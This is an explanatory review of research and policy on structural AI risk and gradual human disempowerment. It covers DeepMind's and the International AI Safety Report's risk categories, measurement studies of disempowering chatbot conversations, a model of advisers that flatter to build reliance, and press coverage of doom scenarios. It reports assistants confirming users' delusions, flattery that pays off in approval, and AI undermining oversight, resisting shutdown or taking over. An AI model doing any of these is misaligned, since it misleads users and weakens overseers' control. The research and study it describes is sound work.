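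Critch and Christiano disagreed about whether aligning every company's AI would make the production web harmless. Under this definition, the production web counts as structural whichever of them was right, because the definition depends on the effect of aligning only one system, and aligning one company's AI would not stop the rest.

According to a later section of the paper, nobody intends a structural harm, and its causes develop slowly enough to leave, in principle, plenty of time to counteract them. This fits a gradual loss of influence well, but Critch's flash war less well. Governments would have years to change their policy of automatic retaliation, but almost no time to respond once the detector malfunctioned.

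The paper's examples range from AI companions that distract people from real relationships to deniable attacks that upset the military balance. Everyone might also rely on the same AI assistant for moral decisions, which could fix today's values in place. Or humanity might gradually lose control as AI takes over more political and economic responsibilities. For this last example, the paper cites several works, including "Gradual Disempowerment", which was then three months old.

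### Why the company concentrated on misuse and misalignment

Google DeepMind gave several reasons for leaving structural risks out. The category is much bigger than the others, and each risk in it may need its own approach. Many of these risks call for new norms or institutions, which are hard for a developer to create. People may also disagree politically about what would count as a solution. For example, engineers can't use a test to decide how much of the economy AI should run, as they can to check whether a model refuses to help with a cyberattack.

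These are good reasons for dividing the work, but they don't show that structural risks are less serious. The paper also left out mistakes, on the grounds that they were much less likely than misuse or misalignment to cause severe harm. It made no such claim about structural risks, saying only that its examples might or might not count as severe.

The point about institutions is stronger for some risks than for others. Google DeepMind can't decide how a country taxes automated companies, but it is competing to build AGI. The paper warned that competitive pressure could lead to "a race to the bottom on safety", and expressed hope that it would help companies agree on standards. A leading developer adds to the pressure on its rivals, so it helps create this structural risk and could help reduce it.

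The claim that there is plenty of time is weaker, because elsewhere the paper describes it as plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030 and then speed up research so much that people will have very little time to notice problems and react. Governments would have to adapt just as quickly. Even if there were more time, it would help only people who still had the power to use it.

The paper did suggest that its technical work would help with structural risks. If developers can train a model to meet even a vague standard, governments can regulate things that are hard to put into exact rules. For example, a regulator could require that AI assistants not encourage people to depend on them. But people would still have to agree on the standard and enforce it against companies that profit from dependence.

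### Systemic risks in the international report

The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of a summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in 2023. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February 2026, with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. This edition divided risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It defined systemic risks as those that result from the wide deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI.

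This category had two parts, labour markets and human autonomy. The evidence on labour markets up to December 2025 was mixed. About 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies, and 40 per cent in emerging ones, included tasks that AI could do or help with. Studies in Denmark and the United States found no effect on total employment. But in the American occupations most exposed to AI, employment had fallen among younger workers since late 2022, while it had held steady or grown among older workers. Demand for freelance writing and translation fell sharply after the release of ChatGPT, while demand for freelance machine learning programming rose by 24 per cent.

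Bengio and colleagues described autonomy as a person's ability to set goals that reflect their own values and to act on them. After several months of working with AI, clinicians in one study were about 6 per cent worse at finding tumours without it. In an experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI system's errors if doing so took extra effort. Tens of millions of people were using AI companions. Some studies linked heavy use to loneliness, while others found that chatbots relieved it.

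These findings are about individuals, whereas "Gradual Disempowerment" is mainly about people's influence over institutions. Doctors who lose some skill may recover it by practising, but even those who keep every skill will have little bargaining power if hospitals no longer need doctors. The section on labour markets covers jobs, wages and inequality, but not whether a government would keep serving people whose work it no longer needed.

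The report comes closest to that larger question where it discusses gaps in the evidence. It notes some researchers' argument that people with weaker decision-making skills would be worse at overseeing AI in critical sectors. Damage to individuals' autonomy might also add up across the economy and politics until it crossed a threshold, an idea very close to Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis. The report calls these possibilities "highly speculative".

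The writers certainly knew the argument, since Kasirzadeh, Douglas, Duvenaud and Davidson belonged to the writing group. Much of the report's caution probably came from its purpose. It was meant to summarise evidence for policymakers, and nobody can yet observe a society that functions without human labour.

### Where loss of control belongs

The international report lists loss of control under malfunctions, alongside unreliable AI systems. Its section on loss of control covers only the active kind, in which AI systems undermine human oversight. In February 2026, the report concluded that existing systems could not yet do this on a dangerous scale. A footnote mentions passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI for important decisions, and refers readers to the pages on autonomy for a partial discussion.

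*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) gives competitive pressure and strong trust in AI as reasons people might hand over decisions in this passive way. The autonomy section covers individual psychology, which partly explains trust but not competitive pressure. The international report discusses competition mainly as a reason companies might cut back on safeguards, so the passive process has no section of its own.

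Google DeepMind drew the line in the same place. Its authors counted unintended, active loss of control as misalignment and gradual loss as structural.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviewed definitions of "loss of control" and found them too different to yield a common one, though they generally described people losing the ability to manage, direct or intervene in AI systems. Gradual disempowerment does not fit this description well, because most people could lose their influence even if every AI system still obeyed its owner. The *Playbook* also ranked cases by how severe the harm is and how hard it is to stop. On those two measures alone, gradual disempowerment could belong in the worst group.

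In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) defined the control that people could lose as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, whether or not this involves controlling AI. A farmer with a great harvest who can't cook will still go hungry. Similarly, people might be able to control their machines and still not get what they want from their economy or government.

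On their account, control has four requirements, and several of the earlier stories can be read as failures of one of them:

- People must be able to set goals and change them.
- They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting. Christiano's police forces break this loop when they suppress complaints, because residents can no longer tell how much crime there is.
- They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. Critch's regulators lose control when the automated companies become too fast for them.
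- The people and organisations they rely on must have compatible goals. Kulveit's example of a tax authority that no longer serves the king fails here.

Gradual loss of control counts under this definition. Kulveit and colleagues had not presented their scenario as "AI loss of control", but Chin and colleagues considered it similar to what they themselves meant by the term. Chin and colleagues also argued that people can lose control without AI gaining any, because AI can disrupt something people depend on.

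The disadvantage is that the definition also covers a great deal else. Chin and colleagues acknowledged that such losses have long been possible and do not require superintelligence. A town that loses its water supply for a day, for example, has lost some control. They dealt with this by treating control as relative to a particular group and a particular level of goals, so a failure at a low level need not spread to higher ones. Using their definition to identify an existential risk would therefore require specifying whose goals are at stake, and which ones.

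### What "systemic risk" means in European law

Bengio and colleagues point out in a footnote that the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, uses "systemic risk" in a different sense. According to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), the Act defines it as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant effect on the European market, either because the models reach many people or because they could harm health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

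*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) quotes the Act's presumption that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ calculations a second would need about 317 years to do this many, while 10,000 such chips would need less than 12 days. Developers of models with systemic risk have extra duties to manage that risk. The rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*.

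An AI model helping an amateur make a biological weapon is a systemic risk under the Act, malicious use in the international report, and misuse in Google DeepMind's scheme. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) notes that the Act's introductory text mentions the danger that AI will make biological and other weapons easier to develop.

If thousands of companies stopped hiring junior translators because ordinary AI models had become good enough, the lost jobs would count as a systemic risk in the international report but probably not under the Act, because the harm would not depend on the special capabilities of the most advanced models.

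The legal meaning is useful to regulators because it gives them a particular model and company to deal with, so somebody is accountable, in Critch and Russell's terms. Its focus on individual models makes it poorly suited to harm that arises when many models interact, none of them especially dangerous by itself.

### Public money for systemic safety

The British government used "systemic" in a sense closer to the international report's. On 22 May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, it announced up to £8.5 million in grants for research on "systemic AI safety", according to the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*. The AI Security Institute's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* described the field as dealing with risks to society "beyond the capabilities of individual models". Suggested topics included labour market changes, critical infrastructure, misinformation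 and how AI agents might interact.

Some of these are misuse risks, but the programme approached them structurally, as Clarke and Whittlestone had suggested in 2022. One suggestion was to limit the spread of fake images by changing the platforms that carry them rather than the models that make them.

Applications opened on 15 October 2024. The first phase offered £4 million for about 20 projects, up to £200,000 each, according to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*. The AI Security Institute later confirmed that it had selected 20 projects and that work on them was under way.

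The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. In March it opened a separate £5 million Challenge Fund, which the UK government presented as part of a "renewed security focus". The fund still covered failures of AI in financial markets, healthcare and energy grids, so the institute continued to address risks outside the models.

In October 2026, the government promised another £120 million for the institute and £100 million for a laboratory on AI and biosecurity, Hürriyet Daily News reported in *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The whole systemic safety programme was worth about 4 per cent of that £220 million. The institute may spend some of the new money on wider social risks, but the government justified the funding as a way to protect infrastructure, public services and businesses from cyber, biological and other "AI-enabled threats".

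## Attempts to measure disempowerment, 2025 to 2026

In "Gradual Disempowerment", Kulveit and colleagues argued from incentives and history. They did not measure how much influence people had or how fast people were losing it, so the paper did little to make the subject less speculative. People have to notice a slow loss of influence before they can correct it, and the usual statistics, such as wages and labour's share of income, may not give a clear warning.

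### What to count

To measure disempowerment in the economy, Kulveit and colleagues proposed tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, and how much money those systems spend unsupervised. For culture, they proposed measuring how much popular content comes from AI, how common and deep people's relationships with AI are, and how well AI can write persuasive prose or invent ideologies. Their political indicators were the complexity of legislation, the use of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces, and whether democratic methods such as voting still affect what happens.

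Kulveit and colleagues tested none of the measures they proposed, and some would be hard to interpret. They suggested legal complexity as a sign that people can no longer understand the law, but laws grow complicated for many reasons, and an AI system could write short, clear laws without any citizen taking part. A count of decisions made by AI would leave out those in which a manager signs whatever the software recommends. They also acknowledged that there is no outside standard for judging how well many institutions serve people.

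In May 2025, Raymond Douglas published a list of projects for anyone who wanted to help. He thought a capable undergraduate could make useful progress on many of them in 10 to 20 hours. He promised to comment on the first ten one-page plans he received, and later noted that seven had arrived.

Some of the projects were historical, such as working out how the printing press shifted power. Others examined the assumptions behind economic models, for example by looking at when property rights have broken down in the past. Douglas also wanted simulations of hundreds of interacting AI agents, to see how ideas spread among them, and tests that reward a model for working well with a person instead of replacing one.

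Measurement was the project he most wished he could work on himself, though he was making no effort to do so. Someone would have to find indicators, forecast them, and allow for important things that are hard to measure. Governments would be natural users of the results, but they might have their own reasons to reduce people's influence. Officials might also improve an indicator without improving what it is meant to measure, as the police forces do in Christiano's scenario.

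In an August 2025 interview, Wiblin and Duvenaud discussed emerging projects, including a "Gradual Disempowerment Index" that would track how much agency people were losing over time. No such index seems to have appeared by December 2026. The closest equivalent is a small website, *Tracking AI Influence*, which collects indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and society. A research stream at the training programme MATS, described in MATS's *Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine*, was looking for economic trends that could predict disempowerment. One example was "a METR graph for job loss", a reference to the research group METR's well-known graph of how long a task AI can complete.

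Indicators of AI's influence are easier to find than indicators that people have lost influence. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* raises the objection that most proposed measures can't distinguish empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. Programmers who let AI write all their code may have lost control of their software, or they may just be getting more done.

The post suggested several ways to tell the difference. Researchers could interview people who use AI in a particular job, or test whether they can predict what a system will do. They could also slip mistakes into the work that a human supervisor is supposed to check, and count how many get through. If a loan officer approves ten obviously bad applications because the software recommended them, the bank has human oversight only on paper. One commenter thought this would catch many failures but miss those that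 come from the institution, such as when a supervisor spots a problem but keeps quiet because reporting it would create legal liability.

### 1.5 million conversations

The most substantial measurements came in January 2026 and concerned another subject on Douglas's list, how talking to AI affects people. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Its two lead authors worked at Anthropic, and Douglas and Duvenaud supervised the work.

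"Who's in Charge? Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World LLM Usage" defines disempowerment in a way that can be identified in a single conversation. A person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince them that the forest is scrubland, pressure them into ranking jobs above wildlife, or draft a public comment that doesn't express what they think. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so a driver who has GPS but can't navigate by the stars is no worse off under this definition.

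A transcript rarely shows someone's real values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compared this to a visit to a doctor, who controls the prescriptions and explains the illness. This creates potential for harm, but whether harm follows depends on what the doctor does.

To protect privacy, the researchers used a tool called Clio, in which language models read the conversations for them. One model filtered out irrelevant chats, such as purely technical ones, and chats in which the user had malicious aims. A stronger model rated each kind of distortion in the remaining chats as none, mild, moderate or severe. Models then described the behaviour, and software grouped similar descriptions so the researchers could read a summary of each group. For the more serious conversations, the stronger model also checked for signs that the harm had happened, such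 as a user regretting a message.

| Kind of distortion | Moderate | Severe | Severe cases per million | Signs of actual harm per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The AI supports questionable beliefs | The AI confirms delusions or makes up information | 760 | 480 |
| Value judgement | The user regularly asks the AI what is right or wrong | The user hands moral judgement to the AI systematically | Between 100 and 760 | None detected |
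| Action | The user regularly hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | Between 100 and 760 | 180 |

A rate of 0.076 per cent equals 760 conversations per million, or about one in 1,300. The 480 conversations with signs of actual reality distortion are not a subset of these, because the models also screened moderate cases for such signs. Sharma and colleagues considered the figures for actual harm a lower bound, since people who regret taking advice don't always go back and tell the chatbot.

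In the severe cases, Claude often agreed with what the user already believed and rarely invented a falsehood. Some users thought relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking them, and Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED". Others asked for romantic messages line by line and sent them unchanged, and a few of them later wrote "it wasn't me". Most of those who had adopted a false belief showed no regret, which suggests they had not noticed anything wrong.

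Potential for distortion was more common in conversations about personal matters. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with about 5 per cent for health and under 1 per cent for software development. Software development accounted for about 40 per cent of all use, which lowers the overall rate.

The sample is so large that random variation changes the figure of 760 by only about 45 either way. Misclassification is a bigger concern. More than 95 per cent of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but this measure counts "severe" as agreeing with "moderate". If the model wrongly rated even one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, that would add 500 false cases per million. The filter also discarded about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept,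 which lowers the count. Sharma and colleagues warned against treating the rates as precise.

They also estimated that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 76,000 severe cases of potential reality distortion daily if its rate matched Claude's. But they expected rates to differ substantially between companies because models and users differ. They published their instructions to the rating models so that other companies could repeat the study.

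### A rising trend and satisfied users

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied change over time in a sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. Signs of actual harm also rose that summer and then fell.

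The increase roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it took several months, so the releases can't be the whole explanation. People also talked to Claude more about sensitive subjects, but the rate rose within those subjects too. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

Better models alone could produce such a trend. Suppose that, of 1,000 rated conversations, 50 are potentially disempowering and 400 are complaints about simple mistakes. If a new model halves the mistakes, 200 complaints disappear, and the same 50 conversations make up 6.25 per cent of the remaining 800 instead of 5 per cent of the original 1,000.

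Users gave a thumbs up to potentially disempowering conversations more often than to the average conversation, for all three kinds of distortion. When there were signs that the harm had happened, conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs still got above-average ratings. Those in which users had acted or judged against their own values got much lower ratings, apparently because people disliked the outcome when they could see it.

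If users reward flattery, training could produce more of it, as Christiano warned. Companies often train their models with a "preference model", which learns to predict which answers people will like. Sharma and colleagues tested whether a standard preference model favors disempowering answers, using 360 invented conversations designed to elicit them. They generated up to 32 answers to each conversation and used the preference model to choose one. Choosing from more answers did not much change how often the chosen answer was disempowering. The preference model therefore did not correct the problem, but it also did not amplify it, as users' ratings suggested it might.

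### From a conversation to a society

Sharma and colleagues proposed a link between their findings and the argument of "Gradual Disempowerment". Before people compete with independent AI agents, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If such teams outperform people working alone, but their work reflects their members' values less faithfully, important economic and cultural work would drift away from what people value, even though a person was involved in all of it.

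For this to happen, disempowerment would have to be common in the work that competition rewards. The study instead found the lowest rates in technical fields and the highest in private life. It also didn't measure whether people who defer to Claude are more productive than those who don't. This outcome is therefore possible, but the data give little reason to think that society has started moving towards it. Culture is a partial exception, since about 5 per cent of conversations about society and culture had at least moderate potential for disempowerment.

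The definition also leaves out much of what worried Kulveit and colleagues. People can count as empowered in any situation, even in prison, as long as they see their circumstances clearly and act on their own values. A translator who loses her job to AI, understands exactly why, and joins a protest that the government ignores would not count as disempowered. A man whose chatbot has convinced him that he is a prophet would count as severely disempowered, even if his employer still needs him. Sharma and colleagues acknowledged this gap, describing the process in the 2025 paper as more permanent, structural and pervasive, and noting that it could happen with or without the kind of disempowerment they measured.

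Severity is also a poor guide to political effect. Hundreds of people with unrelated delusions don't push a government in any particular direction, but a slight, uniform slant in the election advice that millions of people get could, even though each conversation might rate as mild.

The researchers could not measure lasting effects because they looked at each conversation separately. They suspected that the harm compounds, since someone who acts on a false belief ends up in a situation shaped by it. Testing this would require following the same people for months, preferably with a comparison group who used a different assistant or none. The same design would help show whether AI had changed people or attracted those who were already in trouble. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute mental health crisis, and vulnerable users were more likely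 to have potentially disempowering conversations.

### Testing the assistant instead

HumanAgencyBench, a test that Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues published in September 2025, measures how assistants behave, not what happens to their users. Language models write simulated requests and grade the assistants' answers on six habits: asking clarifying questions, avoiding manipulation of the user's values, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning and maintaining social boundaries.

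Sturgeon and colleagues found that AI assistants gave low to moderate support to users' agency, with large differences between companies and between the behaviors tested. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation, so a model can score well on average and still have a serious weakness. More capable models were not consistently more supportive.

Because every assistant faces the same requests, the test can compare companies, which Sharma and colleagues couldn't do. It also gives credit for teaching people, whereas their definition ignores most lost skills. But no real user takes part, so a high score doesn't show that anyone becomes more independent. People might find the clarifying questions annoying and switch to an assistant that just answers. The test is even weaker evidence about the 2025 paper's claim, since every assistant could get full marks in an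 economy that had stopped hiring people.

### When flattery pays

In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (August 2026), Adam Oberman of McGill University uses a mathematical model to examine the assumption that an assistant limited to giving advice is safe because people can ignore it. He treats reliance as something the adviser can change. His example is a driver who checks a navigation app's directions at first, stops checking because they are usually right, and a year later can't find the way alone.

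Let ε be the fraction of the time that a person does what the adviser says. After each round of advice it becomes

(1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε),

where η is how much the latest message builds reliance and δ is how quickly reliance fades. If η is 0.01 and nothing fades, a person who starts out fully independent follows the advice 1 per cent of the time after one such message and about 10 per cent after ten.

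The adviser earns approval from the user in each round. A flattering message that builds dependence is slightly less useful than a plain answer, so it loses some approval now. But Oberman assumed that people who rely on the adviser question it less and rate it higher, so the adviser recovers a little approval in every later round. Whether flattery increases the adviser's total approval therefore depends on how long the relationship lasts.

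In his numerical example, a flattering message lowers approval by 0.1 units in the round it is sent and raises it by 0.01 in each later round. The adviser values each round at 95 per cent of the one before. In a session of 15 rounds, flattery in the first message produces a later gain of 0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴), or about 0.097, which is less than the initial loss. A sixteenth round raises the gain to about 0.102, so flattery becomes worthwhile even though the adviser's goal and the user's character are the same.

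If the relationship has no fixed end, this adviser's best strategy is to flatter for 64 rounds and then stop. By then the person follows its advice about 47 per cent of the time. In the example, the person would always choose a hard but valuable task if left alone, but the adviser can recommend an easy, worthless one. The person is then sure to do the valuable task in only about 53 per cent of rounds.

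Oberman used the model to compare safeguards. A safety check before release doesn't help, because reliance grows afterwards. A fixed cap on influence limits how much control the person can lose from then on, and wiping the adviser's memory often enough stops it from gaining anything by flattery. Neither measure undoes the effects of choices the person has already made.

The model contains no data from users, and its results depend heavily on some of its assumptions, including that flattery lowers approval at first. The ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied suggest that users may like flattery immediately. If so, it would be rewarded even in a short session, and wiping the memory would not remove the incentive to flatter. Their data can't settle this, because each rating covered a whole conversation. The model also leaves out people who use advice to form a better plan of their own, and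 people whose goals change as they talk to the adviser.

Oberman presented his work as a formal version of the phenomenon in "Gradual Disempowerment", but his model describes a person coming to need an adviser, while Kulveit and colleagues were mainly concerned that institutions would stop needing people. The two processes could reinforce each other, since a population that relies on AI for its opinions may be slow to object when it loses its influence. But Oberman's guarantees cover one relationship at a time, and he pointed out that the officials who would have to enforce a cap on influence are also users.

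### What AI agents are doing

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) provided evidence about the wider economy. Merlin Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, catalogued 177,436 tools that developers published for AI agents between November 2024 and February 2026. A tool is software that lets an agent do something beyond writing text, such as search a database, send an email or make a payment.

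Stein found that agents were increasingly using tools that change something, such as a file or a bank balance, rather than tools that only read information. These action tools rose from 27 to 65 per cent of use in 16 months. Software development still accounted for 67 per cent of tools and 90 per cent of downloads. Most action tools supported work of medium importance, such as editing files, but tools for financial transactions were growing fast.

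AI was also helping to build the tools. The share of new tool packages that showed signs of AI assistance rose from 6 per cent in January 2025 to 62 per cent by February 2026. If this continues, agents may gain new capabilities faster than people can review them.

In March 2026, Stein nevertheless described the structural risks of AI agents as "mostly theoretical". The examples were agents that flood emergency lines with calls, or that all withdraw money from a bank at once because they run on similar models. This judgement was part of the background to the study, and the data could not have confirmed it, since a catalogue of tools doesn't record whether an emergency line was overloaded or a worker lost influence. The judgement also covers only agents, so it doesn't rule out structural harm from other uses of AI, such as screening job applicants.

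The usage figures also have limits. Stein could match only about a fifth of the tool packages to download records, and downloads measure installations, not how often agents used the tools. Developers who were experimenting probably account for much of the download total.

Still, this kind of monitoring comes closer than the chat studies to the economic indicators that Kulveit and colleagues proposed in 2025, which included unsupervised spending by AI. Stein tracked payment tools as part of a trial with the British government's financial authorities. To measure unsupervised spending, regulators would also need to learn how much money the agents moved and whether a person approved each payment.

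## How the subject reached the press

The first reports on "Gradual Disempowerment" appeared in outlets read mostly by people who already followed AI. One was The Decoder, an AI news site. Its article, *Study warns*, followed the paper's abstract closely and contrasted a slow loss of human influence with the sudden takeovers that researchers usually discuss. It also listed the proposed remedies, including taxes and social norms to limit AI's influence, and AI delegates to represent people's interests. The article quoted nobody outside the research team, and it called the paper a "study", which may have led readers to expect data.

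The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticized the usual way of thinking about AI risk more than he did the paper. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he divided the problem into two phases. Failing in the first means losing outright, but even if people get through it, they still have to keep control in the second, when AI is better than they are at practically everything. He thought people could also plan to give up control and try to make the result good, but that losing it by accident would probably turn out much worse.

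### The Guardian essay

David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, presented the argument in an essay for the Guardian in spring 2025, which the Guardian Weekly reprinted on 9 May. Duvenaud (2025), in *Will AI make us obsolete?*, began with the teams at big AI laboratories that study how rogue systems might escape or conspire. He then described a "more mundane" danger that could arise without any plot, in which developers simply keep building better replacements for people.

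Most of his present-day evidence was about the quality of AI's work. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Are humans becoming obsolete?*, a summary from his own university, he cited studies in which people couldn't tell AI-generated content from human work and rated AI doctors higher for bedside manner. He predicted that companies would stop hiring because they expected better AI workers the following year, and that people who still had jobs would spend more and more of their time accepting an AI assistant's suggestions.

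The evidence supports only the first step of the forecast. A patient may prefer an AI doctor's manner while the hospital still needs human doctors to examine, operate and take responsibility. Duvenaud wanted people to track AI's influence, regulate it, get better at organising themselves, and learn how to steer civilisation as a whole, which is closer to a research programme than a policy.

### What the long interviews added

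In a conversation with Robert Wiblin, which 80,000 Hours recorded on 21 August 2025, Duvenaud answered many more objections than would fit in an essay. Wiblin was unsure what to think, and said that some readers considered the paper's scenarios very unlikely, while others found them likely but not necessarily bad.

One objection drew on the economic theory of comparative advantage, which implies that people and machines can both gain from trade even if machines are better at everything. People should therefore be able to find work at some wage. Duvenaud accepted this in principle but thought the cost of dealing with people could cancel the gain. If a person's work is worth $5 an hour but supervising them and correcting their mistakes costs $6, a company would lose money even if the person worked for nothing. Duvenaud compared this to hiring 12-year-olds, whom most employers wouldn't want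 even at a dollar an hour. He expected people to regard a human surgeon in much the same way once machines were safer.

Duvenaud also had an unusual account of how people might lose their political freedom. If they live on a universal basic income, the main way to become richer is to persuade the government to pay their group more, so many will become full-time activists. Today, most people have to work and can't block roads all day. If 30 or 40 per cent of the population had the time, he thought, the state would have to restrict protest or collapse.

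Wiblin saw a tension here, since people would apparently lose power because they had become so good at making trouble. Duvenaud agreed that he meant this. Governments would have a new reason to restrict people's freedom and would lose an old reason to protect it, because the economy would no longer need people to move around and do business. This mechanism is clearer than the paper's general claim that states will care less about people they don't need, but it assumes that governments would answer protest with repression. They might prefer to pay people more, especially if machines had made the country rich.

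Wiblin asked why honest AI advisers wouldn't warn everyone in time. Duvenaud called such advice the biggest reason for hope, but he doubted whether governments would let citizens have it. Most people agree that an AI system should refuse to help build a bomb, but a government might also forbid it to help organise a very effective protest. Officials would then have AI that did whatever they asked, while everyone else would have a restricted version.

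He expected the early years to be pleasant, with cheap goods and better services, and the danger to come when land or energy grew scarce again. A family living on an acre of land might then seem selfish, because the same resources could run millions of virtual beings with a better moral claim to them. Another long interview, the Future of Life Institute's *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover (with David Duvenaud)* (2025), released on 23 December, covered the related worry that aligning AI with humanity might itself become unpopular.

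### A 70 to 80 per cent chance of "doom"

Duvenaud told Wiblin that he put the probability of doom by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent. He used "doom" to mean a world that had lost almost everything he values, even if people weren't literally dead. For example, someone might have forced them to become poor digital copies that nobody ever ran.

Wiblin had asked how the risk divided between sudden and gradual routes, but Duvenaud gave only a total, so the number is not the probability of gradual disempowerment alone. He thought a mixture of the two was most likely. People would gradually lose touch with the state while it automated much of the military, and then a coup, an alignment failure or some other fast takeover would finish the process. He said the paper was meant to show that people could lose control even without a fast takeover.

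Most of the estimate also depends on what counts as a bad outcome. Wiblin asked what it would be if Duvenaud were content with a busy future full of intelligent beings whose activities he didn't find beautiful. Duvenaud lowered it to 5 or 10 per cent, the chance that a single stable power would take over and get its values mostly wrong. At least 60 percentage points of his original estimate come from futures in which more competitive beings replace humanity. Someone who accepted his whole forecast could still report a much lower probability of doom, though few people would, since he, his family and most other people might die in these futures.

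Duvenaud described his own analysis as amateurish and hoped it would provoke historians, sociologists and economists into doing better. He thought society needed much better ways of forecasting, governing and coordinating before people lost their leverage. He said hardly anyone opposes better institutions, but he thought people neglected using AI to help design them and recognising how high the stakes were. He and others, including Alec Radford, one of the creators of GPT, were also trying to develop a test of long-range forecasts by training a language model only on text written before 1930. They could then measure how much probability it gave to real headlines from 1940, improve the method, and use it with a modern model to forecast the 2030s.

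### Extinction in the news, September 2026

A year later, AI catastrophe became a major news story, though the coverage was mostly about its sudden forms. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, a column for the technology site VentureBeat, Franzen (2026) traced this to three events. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that neither it nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then said he personally put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for laboratories and countries to cooperate on pacing development, and warned that AI might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

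Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, an explainer from the same week, described two broad paths to catastrophe: people using very powerful AI as a weapon, or people losing control of it. Its account of the second path covered only rogue systems that copy themselves, resist shutdown or attack infrastructure. The slow version of losing control got only half a sentence, in a note that some people's definition of doom includes "humanity's loss of control over society". Axios discussed competition in a passage on the pressure that investors and Chinese rivals put on AI companies, but treated it as an obstacle to safety measures, whereas Critch had treated it as a danger in itself.

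The explainer also reported probabilities of doom ranging from 10 to 99.99 per cent, and warned that people meant different things by "doom". For example, Hubinger's figure is for extinction within ten years, while Duvenaud's is for the loss of nearly everything valuable by 2100, so the gap between them is a poor measure of how much the two men disagree.

On 23 September, the Associated Press published *A look at AI doomsday scenarios that researchers say could put humanity at risk* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026), a survey of the best-known scenarios. It described nuclear winter, bioweapons, runaway AI and an AI takeover of the internet, none of which is a gradual loss of influence. ABC News carried the survey the same day, and the insurance site Claims Journal reprinted it a week later.

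On nuclear war, Ortutay and Chan wrote that many researchers worry more about people using AI against their enemies than about AI deciding to end humanity. They cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which concluded that AI could not at present cause the use of nuclear weapons, but that this might change if countries built it into their decisions to launch. In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example of submarine tracking, AI doesn't have to be involved in the launch decision. Newspaper readers therefore learned about nuclear war, Zwetsloot and Dafoe's clearest example of a structural risk, without learning what made the risk structural.

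The survey came closest to describing a slow catastrophe when it quoted Bostrom on a "false utopia", in which people have irreversibly lost things essential to human flourishing. But Ortutay and Chan used the quotation to explain his example of a superintelligence that turns the Earth into paper clip factories. In that example, as in his 2002 scenario, the loss comes from one machine with the wrong goal.

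Critics of the extinction warnings didn't always focus on institutions either. Franzen worried less about AI killing everyone than about some people using it to "oppress, hurt and kill" others, which is mainly a misuse risk.

### The CBS article

On 19 October 2026, CBS News published *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* (2026), an article devoted to gradual disempowerment. Three weeks earlier, the network had published *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?* (2026), a report on AI that teaches itself to become smarter.

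The reporter, Shaun Raviv, began with the stream of new digital assistants from technology companies, including Meta's Muse, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's dots. These products show that companies want people to hand over more tasks. They are weaker evidence that people have lost influence, since a person who lets an assistant book a flight can still decide where to go. A larger loss of influence, which one researcher called "a civilization-scale problem", is a forecast. The article's summary presented it as one, saying that researchers thought the time to prepare was now.

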